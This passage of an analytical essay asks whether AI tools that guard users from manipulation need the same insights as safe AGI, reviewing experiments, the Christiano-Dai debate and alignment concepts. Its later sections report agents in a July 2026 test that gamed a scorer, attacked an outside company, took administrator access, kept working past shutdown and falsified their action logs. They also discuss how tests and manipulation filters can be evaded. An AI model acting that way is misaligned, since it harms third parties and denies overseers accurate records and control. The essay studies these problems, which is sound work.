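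Both of those banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective. But people who saw them were about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner. The experiment can't exclude a small benefit. The estimated reductions in people's belief that they were in the right were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the true reductions could be around 0.2. A third banner, which said only that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect on anything.

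The two results may be compatible. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually argued against what people already thought, so people who became more sceptical of it kept their own opinions. A flatterer supports the opinion a person already has, so doubting the flatterer gives her no reason to change it. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, warnings will protect Ruth better from a chatbot that argues against her views than from an advertiser's chatbot that agrees with everything she says about her body. Labels may also protect shoppers poorly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 people and five frontier models, found that disclosures modelled on existing e-commerce rules did not seem to be enough to make people aware of AI persuasion.

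Even where the warning worked, Orchinik and Rand's experiments don't show whether it made people more discerning or just harder to persuade, because no participant talked to an honest, balanced chatbot. People's general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, which is mildly encouraging. Still, a warning that halves the effect of a sound essay as well as a slanted one hasn't helped people tell them apart.

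### Defenders that watch the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool closer to a personal defender. An animated dog sits beside a chat window while a language model reads each of the chatbot's replies. If the model detects manipulation, the dog barks, names the kind it suspects and asks the user a question to make her think again. She can dismiss the question and carry on.

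The builders took their idea of harm from DarkBench, a test of chatbots that lists kinds of manipulative behaviour. The watchdog looks for five:

- hollow flattery;
- favouring a brand;
- claiming human feelings or memories;
- slipping in topics that nobody raised;
- harmful advice.

In the experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten of its 28 replies to include a manipulative suggestion. People without a dog followed 71.7 per cent of these suggestions, while people with one followed 53.7 per cent. In one case, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more than its neighbour and had worse reviews. Half of the people without a dog chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those with one.

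Each group had just 30 people, so these figures are rough. Other versions did less well. Teaching people about the five patterns in advance lowered the rate to about 60 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When people had to write an answer to the dog before continuing, the rate was 63 per cent, which didn't differ significantly from the rate with no dog.

The participants could also flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80 per cent never correctly flagged one. The dog didn't change this, so it affected people's choices without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. This suggests that Ruth wouldn't notice much of what her defender missed.

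The dog also barked too often. In the group that could dismiss its questions, it caught about 8.7 of the ten scripted replies but barked at about 4.1 of the other 18, so around a third of its barks were apparently false alarms. (A few may have been right, since human reviewers found manipulation in about 2 per cent of the supposedly harmless replies.) Manipulation was unusually common in this experiment. If only one reply in a hundred were manipulative, a dog with the same error rates would be wrong about 96 per cent of the times it barked, and Ruth would probably stop listening to it. Most phishing alarms can be false for the same reason, which is that harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones.

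*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests what a perfect detector of manipulation could achieve, without trying to build one. In its experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a hidden and harmful aim, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions. Before each reply, the AI had to write a plan that stated which manipulative tactic it was about to use, if any, and the aim this served. The interface read these plans and, from the third reply on, labelled the manipulative messages. Users could click to see which words to be wary of and why.

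On a 100-point scale, people without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, while people with them moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. No real defender could read an opponent's plan like this, although Tarsney's proposal to make companies disclose their prompts would provide some of the same information.

Detection may also have contributed less to this result than it seems. The interface began with a general notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the researchers didn't test that notice separately from the detailed labels. Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning alone produced a large reduction. If the notice caused most of the effect, the experiment mainly shows that suspicious people are harder to persuade.

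### How well people agree about manipulation

DISARM first tried to build a detector that read only the conversation. Two of its researchers labelled 100 replies by hand to establish the right answers. Their labels agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with either set, so the team abandoned the attempt.

Researchers often measure this kind of agreement with a statistic called kappa:

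κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two people label the same set of messages. Each labels half of them as manipulative, and the two give the same label to 70 per cent of the messages. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so κ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

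Disagreement between people limits the score any detector can get. In this example, the detector can agree with both people on at most 70 per cent of the messages, and it must disagree with one of them on each of the other 30 per cent. Its average agreement with the two can't be higher than 70 + 30/2 = 85 per cent, so the score wouldn't show whether it classified the messages better than both of them.

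How much people agree depends heavily on what they have to label. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the study by Shen and colleagues that DISARM builds on, two trained people rated how manipulative whole conversations were, from 1 to 5. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) uses tightly defined categories of cognitive bias to label comments that AI agents posted covertly in a field experiment that was later discontinued.

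| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between a language model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Tactics and hidden aims in a reply | κ from 0.35 to 0.49 | κ from 0.01 to 0.11 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | How manipulative a conversation was, from 1 to 5 | Identical ratings for 35% of 17 conversations; α = 0.61 (α is similar to κ) | Correlation of 0.57 |
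| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Whether a reply contained any of five patterns | κ = 0.78 | No κ reported; the model matched the script about 80% of the time |
| *How Far Did They Go?* | Cognitive biases in a comment | κ = 0.84 | κ = 0.90 and 0.92 |

Narrow categories help both people and machines. The very high figures in the last row are an upper bound, because the researchers revised the categories after looking at the test comments. People can agree that something is manipulative but not on how manipulative it is. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the ratings separated conversations with a manipulative AI from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even though the two raters seldom gave the same number. A defender also needs something like that number, because it has to decide which messages are bad enough to stop.

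Larger tests often rely on language models for the right answers. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) used a system of cooperating models to label examples of misleading selection and omission, and had two graduate students check 100 of the examples. A detector's score on such a test largely measures its agreement with another model. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 language models for 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. It also relies on an AI judge, and acknowledges that judging covert manipulation involves subjective interpretation.

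### Has learned judgement replaced the insights?

A critic of Kamyshev can make a good case from these trials. None of the teams had a theory of human welfare or an exact definition of manipulation. They gave ordinary language models short descriptions of what to look for, and some of the resulting tools changed how people felt or what they chose. Feeds based on five quite different ideas of a good feed all seemed to have effects in the same direction. By the earlier standard, brewers didn't need microbiology, and these tools likewise worked without the insight. The results resemble the successes in software security and DNA screening, except that these tools protected minds.

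Someone who agrees with Kamyshev can answer that the builders removed the hard part in advance. Hardly anyone defends partisan violence or wants to pay more for a worse hotel. The trials contain few cases like the letter from Ruth's friend, where sensible people would disagree about whether the defender should step in. When researchers asked people to label subtler tactics in free conversation, they agreed less often and the detector failed.

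The trials were also short, except for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which ran for six months. The warnings and the watchdog were each tested in a single session, so nobody knows whether people would still pay attention to them after a month.

More importantly, nothing in these trials was trying to get past the defence. The people who posted on X didn't know about the extension. The watchdog's opponent had to use the five kinds of manipulation that the watchdog was set up to detect, at fixed points in the conversation, and the AI in the DISARM experiment had to reveal its plans. An advertiser who tested thousands of messages against Ruth's filter would face no such restrictions.

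On this evidence, the critic is right about harms that people can list and mostly agree on, as long as modest protection is enough. The watchdog's users still followed more than half of the manipulative suggestions. The trials give little support to either side on subtle manipulation by a capable opponent, because nobody has tested the tools under those conditions.

A harder trial could decide between the two. Researchers would give people a defender for six months and have them talk to several persuaders, some honest and some with hidden aims, without saying which were which. The dishonest persuaders could practise against copies of the defender, and its builders could retrain it but not write down a new theory. If the defender sharply reduced the dishonest persuaders' influence for the whole six months and left the honest ones about as persuasive as before, then learned judgement would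 be enough and Kamyshev would be wrong about defenders of this kind.

If the defender failed, judges who knew each persuader's aims could review the messages it got wrong to find out what was missing. If the judges couldn't agree on what it should have done, there would be no correct labels for it to learn from, and what was missing would be the account of good and bad influence that Kamyshev asked for. If they agreed easily, but the persuaders found new weaknesses faster than the builders could repair the old ones, a better theory of what is good for Ruth wouldn't solve the problem.

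## Does defence against a capable manipulator need more than safe AGI does?

An AI can be harmless and still fail to protect anyone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared such an AI to a window, which is "benign" but won't keep out a sight that drives you mad. He calls an AI malign only if it actively optimises for something bad, so an AI that does its best for Ruth but lets a ruinous message through is still benign. How well it copes with other people's AI is a separate question, and he hoped that a benign and powerful AI might cope well enough.

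He was answering Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a longtime writer on AI safety and philosophy. Dai wouldn't call an AI benign if it let messages from other AIs lead its user to false conclusions about her own values. This is partly a dispute about the word "benign", but it matters for Kamyshev's claim. Safe AGI only has to avoid causing a catastrophe through its own aims or errors, so it could let such messages through, whereas a personal defender has to stop them. If stopping a capable manipulator takes insights that safe AGI can do without, then D (what a defender needs) contains something that S (what safe AGI needs) lacks, and Kamyshev's claim is too weak.

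### Corruption by accident and on purpose

A machine learning system tends to behave sensibly on inputs like those it was trained on and can go badly wrong on others. Attackers exploit this with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the system fail. Dai sees no reason why human judgement about what is good should be free of the same fault, since people also formed it in a limited range of situations.

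He separates two ways AI could take advantage of this. In one, nobody means any harm. Helpful AIs might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up. They might invent pleasures that some part of us can't resist, like much stronger versions of video games. An AI that tries to find out what Ruth most wants has to search through possibilities, and the one that excites her most may be an adversarial example. She might also ask it for the best arguments on some moral question and get ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

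In the other case, someone shifts people's values on purpose. If many people own powerful AIs, each owner can gain by using one to shift other people's values in a convenient direction, even when the victims lose more than the manipulator gains.

One objection is that Ruth's values can't be mistaken, because there is nothing else to compare them with. Dai answers that her values probably make sense only in a small range of situations. Outside that range, her reactions may be close to random, and an AI that treated them as her real wishes would be maximising noise.

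The objection that people can reason is harder to answer. Ruth doesn't have to trust her first reaction, and explicit reasoning has served people well in conditions very unlike those their ancestors lived in. Dai agrees that careful thought and gut feeling can check each other, and that we feel confused when they disagree. But sometimes both are wrong in the same direction, and sometimes we are so confident in one that we ignore the other. He thinks cults and Nazism may show that human persuaders can undermine this safeguard, and he doubts it would hold against much stronger optimisation. These examples are suggestive, though people joined such movements for many reasons besides persuasion.

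Christiano agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He disagreed mainly about how important and tractable the problem was compared with other problems.

### Why simple values are easier to guard

Kamyshev thought defence was harder than attack, and Dai's reason is that success at manipulation is easier to measure. An AI learning to manipulate Ruth only has to check whether she bought the diet plan or adopted the opinion, while an AI learning to defend her needs to know which of her changes of mind were manipulation and which came from useful information. She could escape the problem by cutting off all contact, but she would have to cut off her friends too, since they might be passing on what other AIs had told them, and she would then have very little to learn from.

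Suppose Ruth has a neighbour who cares only about the glory of his god and is certain he is right. He can tell his AI to block anything that might change his values, and he thinks he loses nothing by this because he has no moral learning left to do. Ruth is unsure about several moral questions and wants to hear good arguments, so she would lose a great deal by giving her AI the same instruction. If the two use their AIs to try to convert each other, the neighbour has the advantage, although Dai thinks that not caring about the corruption of one's values is probably an error.

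Ruth's defender would face this difficulty even if it were perfectly faithful to her. It has to let some influence through because she wants it to, and a manipulator can try to use any kind of influence it allows.

### Screening messages for their effects

Christiano once wrote a story about how alignment might fail, in which AI nevertheless keeps most people away from machine-made manipulation. Dai asked how this could work unless people shut themselves up with a few trusted humans and AIs. Christiano had no short answer, but he described several measures that would work together:

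- People ignore messages from strangers, and nobody can force information in front of them.
- Automated systems read most messages first and tell the user what effect each is meant to have, so that she can decide whether to read it and how to respond.
- Senders put down a deposit or accept legal liability, and they pay if the recipient would judge on reflection that they had harmed her.

The deposits could make up for weak detection. If an advertiser has to stake $100 on each message and investigators later catch one in twenty of the manipulative ones, each manipulative message costs the advertiser $5 on average, which is probably more than it earns. Somebody still has to decide what Ruth would judge harmful on reflection, but they can take their time and need to be right only about the cases they pursue.

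Christiano compared the situation to computer security. He thought it might be too hard for civilisation to handle, though it didn't seem especially hard in principle. He expected some people to be more careful than others. Those who were easiest to manipulate would in effect lose their say over the future for a while, though many might regain it later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare. Even a temporary loss of this kind is a serious one for a system of protection to accept.

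### The patient persuader

Dai imagined telling his AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano believed some religion or moral theory and began to spread it. The AI would try to avoid looking suspicious. Dai asked how Christiano's software would tell this from an ordinary friendship in which two people discuss what is right.

Dai himself tried to design a filter that would model what the real Wei Dai might naturally say and flag anything unusual for him. But people change their minds. If Dai came to an unexpected conclusion, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would make him look compromised and could get him blocked, so he might keep it to himself. Moral progress would depend on what the filters predicted people would say. If the filters were wrong, people would find it hard to cooperate on improving them, because any proposed improvement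 might be part of an attack.

Christiano instead had in mind a filter that would look at a message's effect on its reader, rather than try to work out whether the sender was malicious. An attacker chooses a message because it predicts the message will lead the reader into error, so a defender that predicts equally well will foresee the error too. If the message makes a false claim, the defender explains the mistake, and if it makes a threat, the defender helps its user follow whatever policy she has for threats.

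Christiano gave a simple model of how this would protect someone. Let X be the judgement Ruth would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the judgement she actually reports, and X″ her defender's best guess about X. An attacker sends her a message M to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well. He claims that if the defender knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push X″ in a direction the attacker can predict.

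We can check this with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Ruth, after ideal deliberation, would conclude that a policy does harm. Left alone, she reports her ideal conclusion 80 per cent of the time. Under M's influence, she says "harmful" 90 per cent of the time when that would be her ideal conclusion, and 60 per cent of the time when it wouldn't.

| Situation | How often Ruth says "harmful" | Defender's estimate if she says "harmful" | Estimate if she says "harmless" | Average estimate |
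|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Message sent, defender knows its effect | 75% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Message sent, defender doesn't know its effect | 75% | 80% | 20% | 65% |

In the second row, Bayes' rule gives 0.45/0.75 = 60 per cent when Ruth says "harmful". The defender trusts her less, and on average the attacker gains nothing. In the third row, the defender takes her words at face value, and the attacker gains 15 points.

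The second row still isn't a good outcome for Ruth, because her defender can now learn less from her opinion about what she would really want. If a message were strong enough to make her say "harmful" in every case, the defender's estimate would stay at 50 per cent. So even when the defender understands everything, an attacker can make Ruth's judgement useless as evidence, though it can't steer the defender. The defender is safe only because it sometimes trusts its own estimate over what Ruth tells it. If she had ordered it to obey her, the attacker could steer it through her. Christiano acknowledged that deferring to a person is quite different from treating what she says as evidence, and that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation to use for X.

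### Choosing among honest messages

Dai's patient persuader doesn't need to write anything that would look odd by itself. In Christiano's version of the attack, it drafts several things a person might naturally say and sends the one that moves the reader furthest towards the chosen belief.

Suppose natural messages about Ruth's job shift her opinion of leaving it by random amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of one point. If a manipulator writes five such drafts and sends the one that shifts her opinion furthest in the direction it wants, the average shift is about 1.16 points. Twenty messages chosen this way add up to about 23 points. The total for twenty unselected messages has a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points, so the drift would stand out. A defender that predicted each shift accurately would have grounds for suspicion after four messages, when the drift would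 be about 4.7 points. Only about one honest correspondent in a hundred would push her that far by chance.

This is the strongest form of Christiano's case. The defender does not have to define manipulation or know what the sender intends, because over time the errors are all in the same direction.

But if the new job really would suit Ruth, her friend's honest letters will also keep moving her towards it, and twenty of them could easily add up to 23 points. Christiano recognised that the defender may not be able to tell a surprising run of persuasive messages from a reasonable case for the conclusion, because only the attacker sees the drafts it threw away. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on things that other people know but Ruth and her AI don't, or when she has reason to defer to a process that includes other people.

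That exception is large. Ruth wants to hear from her friend because the friend knows what it's like to work at the new firm. Moral discussion is often the same, because people learn from others' experience of illness, poverty or war. A defender could ask for independent accounts of the firm, which would help with facts that several people know. Independent accounts would help less with a moral argument, where the sources may disagree for reasons nobody can sort out.

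In Dai's final version of the attack, the AI uses an argument of this kind. It imitates a normal conversation about philosophy and leads Christiano to a false conclusion by steps in which neither he nor his AI can find the mistake. A defender as clever as the attacker would know that the conversation was going to change his mind, but not whether he ought to change it. The mathematics above doesn't help, because even if both sides could predict the effect perfectly, the defender would still need to know which conclusion ideal deliberation favours.

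Christiano replied that he had misunderstood the sort of attack Dai meant. He had pictured attacks on people going about their ordinary business, while Dai was describing people trying to settle together what is right, when some of them may be sabotaging the attempt. Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about the first kind of attack, at least if Ruth's defender is as capable as the attacker. The diet company makes claims about a diet, and there are facts about whether it works. His reply about the second kind was mostly that people should postpone the discussion.

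### A theory of good reasoning

Dai's answer is metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. He proposes "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which AI would support people's philosophical thinking and correct their errors, using a true theory of how such thinking ought to go. The theory would do for moral argument roughly what a proof checker does for mathematics. A proof checker rejects a bad step however convincing the proof sounds, whether or not the author meant to deceive anyone.

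Nobody has such a theory. Dai thinks we know almost nothing about philosophy except that some human brains can do it and that there seems to be progress in it. When people can't check their ideas by experiment or proof, their opinions tend to drift apart, as they do in politics and religion. He expects a usable theory would take many decades even after somebody found a promising approach, which is one reason he wants a long pause in AI development.

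There are two main objections. The first is that many people will judge any theory of good reasoning by whether it contradicts beliefs they already hold. If a theory implies that a man's reasons for his faith are bad, he may reject the theory and keep the faith, and anything that could persuade him to accept the theory might work equally well for a false one. The second is that there may be no good theory to find.

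Dai hopes people could come to agree on metaphilosophy much as they mostly agree about what counts as correct mathematics or science. People might accept a theory that undermined some of their beliefs because they found it attractive enough, or because nobody had yet worked out which beliefs it undermined. The theory might also help with the philosophical question of what to do about those who refuse to accept it. Dai would find it very strange if there were no good theory, because then no amount of thought could establish how good an argument is, even in the philosophy of mathematics. But the strangeness of a conclusion is weak evidence against it in a subject that Dai himself says we barely understand.

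These questions remain open. Forethought's 2026 interview with Dai covered whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI on crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the leading systems' wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. It also covered the main alternative, which is that well-designed institutions could secure a good future without philosophical agreement.

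Ruth's defender doesn't need metaphilosophy to deal with the diet advertisement, but it might need it to deal with a brilliant essay arguing that she has no duties to people not yet born, or that her only duties are to them. So metaphilosophy belongs in D only if an adequate defender has to protect moral thinking from a persuader whose mistakes people can't find. Even then, a model might learn to reason about such questions as well as the best human philosophers do, without anyone being able to state the theory. We would have trouble finding out whether it had, because we have no agreed test for good philosophy.

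Metaphilosophy may also belong in S. An AGI that gives sincere but wrong moral arguments to everyone who asks could do immense damage, which is Dai's first problem. If the only remedy is a theory of good reasoning, safe AGI and the defender both need that theory, and it is one of the hardest insights they could share. Whether safe AGI needs it depends on whether a slow corruption of human values counts as a catastrophe. Dai would say it does, while someone mainly worried about extinction might say it doesn't.

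### Putting the hard questions off

Perhaps nobody has to solve metaphilosophy first. Another reply is that AI should help stabilise the world so that people can do the philosophy themselves afterwards. Christiano likewise wanted to postpone moral deliberation until after the period of rapid technological change. In the meantime, people could tell their AIs not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good.

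One version puts some people in a secure place with time to think, while an AI gathers and holds resources for them. The AI would need to understand what it means to keep the place secure and leave its occupants in control, which takes much less philosophy than understanding ethics, and it wouldn't need to do the latter. Christiano thought that even one person thinking for a day could make a useful start, because the occupants would only need to become a little wiser without losing their values, and then carry on.

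Dai doubted this would be so easy, because an attacker might find a loophole in the AI's idea of "secure" and get a message through. Christiano answered that the AI could simply relay no messages, and that guarding people is no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware. Dai pointed out that an AI can copy itself, spread out and compare its copies to detect tampering, which people can't do.

Dai also thought that people couldn't put off some philosophical problems. AIs may soon have to decide how to bargain with one another, or whether it's safe to adopt a new way of improving themselves. Christiano thought such later hurdles would at most halve the value of learning to control AI. For example, suppose people have a 20 per cent chance of learning to coordinate well before dangerous AI arrives. If nothing threatened them afterwards, controlling AI would save them in the other 80 per cent of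 cases. If later hurdles would be fatal without good coordination, and people had an even chance of learning to coordinate before reaching them, controlling AI would still save them in 40 per cent of all cases.

Dai thought an even chance was far too generous. Even badly aligned AIs would mostly want to prevent a technology that could destroy everything, so they might join a pact against it. But they could benefit from a philosophical problem that slowed only the AIs that had to wait for humans to think, so they would have no reason to join a pact to wait. His argument is persuasive if such AIs exist and are strong enough to matter, though controlling AI is partly meant to prevent that.

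Delay is less useful for Ruth. She can put off questions about future generations, but she has an election coming up and a job offer that expires. Christiano himself worried that people might not put their moral arguments on hold, and might instead go on arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere.

### Does a defender have to match its attacker?

Christiano's argument about equal foresight suggests that a defender generally needs at least the attacker's capabilities. We can call this the symmetry thesis. If it is true, Ruth's protection depends on whether her defender keeps up with the best persuaders, and AI already persuades people better than elite debaters do.

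Defence doesn't always need the same insights as safe AGI. A cheap phone can encrypt a message that a supercomputer can't read. A rule that blocks every weight-loss advertisement works however cleverly advertisers word them, as long as the defender can recognise the subject. Deposits work against senders much cleverer than the defender if somebody eventually catches enough of them. Ruth can also refuse to talk to strangers' chatbots at all.

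The thesis looks much more plausible for a defender that judges each message on its merits. Ruth's rule against diet advertisements would also hide an advertisement warning that the diet is dangerous, and a ban on strangers would have kept out most of the authors who have changed her mind for the better. To block only the manipulative messages, a defender has to predict how each message will affect her, and a persuader that predicts this better can get past it. A weak defender can therefore keep Ruth safe by isolating her, while a stronger one lets her hear from more people.

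Equal capability may not be enough, either. The attacker can know things about the new firm, or about the drafts it discarded, that the defender couldn't work out however intelligent it was. The attacker can also spend an hour on one message, while the defender has a hundred to read that day. If the argument is philosophical, both may be equally unable to tell whether it's sound, which helps the attacker because it only needs Ruth to believe the argument. But the defender has known Ruth for longer, sees messages from many senders, and can make her wait before she acts. Nobody has measured how these advantages balance, and the balance is probably different for a diet advertisement than for a moral argument.

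### Can a strong defender stay narrow?

A defender that matches the best persuaders can have only one job, but it needs broad abilities to do it. To predict how a message will affect Ruth, it must understand her beliefs, moods and friendships, as well as whatever subject the message is about.

Those abilities are dangerous in themselves, because a very good detector of persuasion has most of what a very good persuader needs. If somebody copies a defender that can accurately score how strongly each message will influence Ruth, they can have a language model write a thousand drafts and send her the one with the highest score.

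This makes the defender's builders worse off than AGI developers in one respect. Some researchers suggest reducing the risk that an AGI will corrupt its users by limiting its capabilities or confining it to a restricted domain, such as engineering. One researcher who took up the suggestion still found it hard to imagine an AGI that understood people well enough to accept correction as they intended, and was superhuman at engineering, but wasn't also superhuman at persuasion. Such an AGI might still be possible, but the defender's builders can't take this approach because the defender has to understand persuasion.

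The builders could instead let the defender only show or hide each message, with no way to write to Ruth. They could even prove that the surrounding software allows nothing else. But hiding messages is a powerful form of influence. Suppose a hundred honest messages about Ruth's job arrive over a year, and from every five the defender shows her only the one that pushes her furthest towards leaving. She reads twenty, and by the arithmetic above her opinion moves by about 23 points, as far as the patient persuader could move it. A defender that also explains mistakes to her, as Christiano and Tarsney would both like, has even more influence.

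Ruth could run several defenders and have them check one another. This helps if they fail in different ways, but defenders built from similar models may share weaknesses. Adversarial examples that fool one image classifier often fool others, even those with different designs. Ruth could also inspect a random sample of the hidden messages, since a defender that was steering her would leave a pattern in what it hid. She could then see the steering if she hadn't already come to agree with it.

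So a defender strong enough to beat the best persuaders while letting good arguments through would be a capable AI with great influence over its user. Its builders would need to know that it was using its understanding of Ruth for her benefit, which is much of what AGI developers need to know about their own systems. That makes the literal reading of Kamyshev's sentence, that defenders need what safe AGI needs, more plausible for strong defenders than for the tools people have tested so far. But D still wouldn't include everything in S, because Ruth's defender doesn't run a laboratory or control weapons, and its builders can switch it off with no loss beyond leaving her inbox unfiltered.

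## What does safe AGI need that a narrow defender does not?

Suppose Kamyshev got everything he asked for, including an exact account of what is good for a person and an exact test for manipulation. The builders of Ruth's defender could put both into a program that reads a message and decides whether to show it, and most of their work would be done. The developers of an AGI could use them too, but their system might answer every question about human welfare correctly and then do something terrible. The defender only decides whether to show a message, while an AGI would make long plans, and its judgments about what is good would protect people only if they controlled those plans.

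### Knowing that something is wrong

Spizzirri compares two machines that answer 2 when someone enters 1 + 1. One looks the answer up in a table and the other does the arithmetic. Likewise, an AI trained on human ratings may respond to moral reasons, or only to whatever raised its ratings. Both kinds of AI would behave well in training but could behave differently elsewhere. Spizzirri admits he has no test to tell them apart.

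An incident in July 2026 shows how far an AI's actions can depart from what it recognises it should do. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents (models that work through many steps and use tools) a security test. Each had to exploit one particular flaw in one program and use no other route. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited that way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and in particular get past a check on their methods that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on.

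METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Großmann quotes the reasoning of one agent that decided to continue: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A better theory of right and wrong would have given this agent no information it hadn't already written down.

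### Three things people call alignment

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three ideals that researchers all call "alignment":

- **Task reliability:** the system does what its developers and users want it to do.
- **Social judiciousness:** the system, in the setting where people use it, doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- **Takeover avoidance:** a very capable system doesn't pursue goals that people would reject, such as taking control from them.

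Kamyshev's complaint about news feeds concerns the second ideal, and most fears about AGI concern the third. Jha and colleagues point out that only a competent system could take over, whereas much social harm comes from systems that do their job badly. More skill usually makes a spam filter safer, but it could make an AGI with the wrong aims more dangerous.

The ideals can therefore conflict. Suppose developers want a chatbot to stop flattering its users, so they give it better access to facts that it can use to contradict them. Jha and colleagues argue that this might also teach the model more about its own situation, which would help a model with bad aims deceive its testers. A step that improved Ruth's defender could then make an AGI built on the same model harder to trust. They leave it to others to measure how often such conflicts occur. If they are right, work on defenders does not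 automatically advance AGI safety, even when the two projects share an insight.

### Goals that match only during training

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. An assistant that earns high ratings for finishing tasks might have learned to do what people want, or to get tasks marked as finished. As long as people mark the tasks correctly, both goals lead to the same ratings. If the assistant learned the second goal and later works where people mark tasks carelessly, it may skilfully get tasks marked as finished without doing what people want. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike the failure of a proxy, it can happen even if every rating was right.

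The July attack may be an example. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to sometimes collaborate with other agents. If that explains why so many agents joined in, they kept a habit that was useful in training when the other agents were breaking into a company. The investigators didn't test this explanation because their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about training.

A classifier that only flags messages can make a similar mistake. If every manipulative message in its training data was an advertisement, it may learn to detect advertisements and let a manipulative letter from a friend through. But it won't make plans to bring about what it has wrongly learned to look for. The result is a wrong flag, which Ruth may be able to spot.

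### Good behaviour in tests

A system that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. Großmann cites 2026 work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models further on texts that describe how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. This suggests that test results can make a model look safer than it is, though it doesn't show that the models planned to deceive anyone.

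A system that can recognise tests can be much harder to catch misbehaving. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary cases. If it behaves the same way in tests, about 300 tests give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If it recognises 99 tests out of 100 and behaves perfectly in those, the testers need about 30,000 for the same chance. An exact account of values wouldn't reduce that number, because the testers already know what good behaviour looks like, but most of their tests don't show them the system's usual behaviour.

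Builders can test a narrow defender in conditions almost identical to ordinary use, but nobody can safely test an AGI by giving it a real chance to seize control of something important. Even a simple classifier can do better in tests than in use, because test messages often resemble the ones it learned from, and one that runs on a language model might also recognise a test. Its builders can reduce both problems by trying it on Ruth's real mail, without hiding anything, and comparing its verdicts with hers.

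### Power as a means

More money, computing power and access to other systems help with most goals. Continuing to run also helps, because a system that is switched off can't finish its task. An AI could therefore seek power or resist shutdown without valuing either for its own sake.

OpenAI's agents were working only towards a passing score, but in the process they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. They also used a hacked computing account belonging to another company's customer to get more internet access.

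Their attitude to shutdown fit the theory less well. METR found that some agents ended their own runs early, probably failing their own tasks, so that the others could learn from what happened. One wrote "Sacrifice rational" while it still had a very large budget left. So these agents did not put their own survival first, but that is only partly reassuring, because the group's project could outlast any of its members. Some agents arranged for their work to continue after they had stopped, so switching off one agent would have achieved little.

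A classifier trained on labelled messages gains nothing by staying switched on. That would change if a company trained Ruth's filter by rewarding it for each month she kept her subscription. The filter can only show or hide messages, but it could get more reward by hiding complaints about itself and reviews of its competitors. Limiting what a system can do is therefore not enough to rule out shutdown avoidance. Its builders also have to avoid rewarding it for long-term effects on the person who can switch it off.

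### Accepting correction

A system that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal, because it would then achieve less of what it now pursues. Spizzirri discusses a remedy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is to make the system uncertain about what people want so that it has a reason to defer to them.

For example, suppose a system thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to people. If it acts without asking, the average result is 2. If it asks someone who always knows the right answer, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, and the average is 5. So it asks. But suppose she is right only with probability q. Asking is then worth

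0.5 × 10q − 0.5 × 6(1 − q) = 8q − 3,

which is more than 2 only if q is above 5/8. A system that considers her less reliable than that will act without asking. It will also stop asking once it is sure the action is worth 10. This kind of corrigibility therefore becomes weaker as the system grows more confident, or as it finds out how easily people are misled. Spizzirri adds that the system is uncertain only about which values people have, and takes for granted that a single scale can represent them.

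Before the July attack, OpenAI had tried to correct the problem by changing the agents' surroundings, but this did not change their tendency to look for ways to exchange messages. In June, agents had gained administrator access to an internal system, and in early July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused several evaluations, replaced the system with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next evening, the new agents were exchanging messages through it again.

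The agents also interfered with the evidence that people would need to correct them. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but the false entries would also mislead people who relied on the records.

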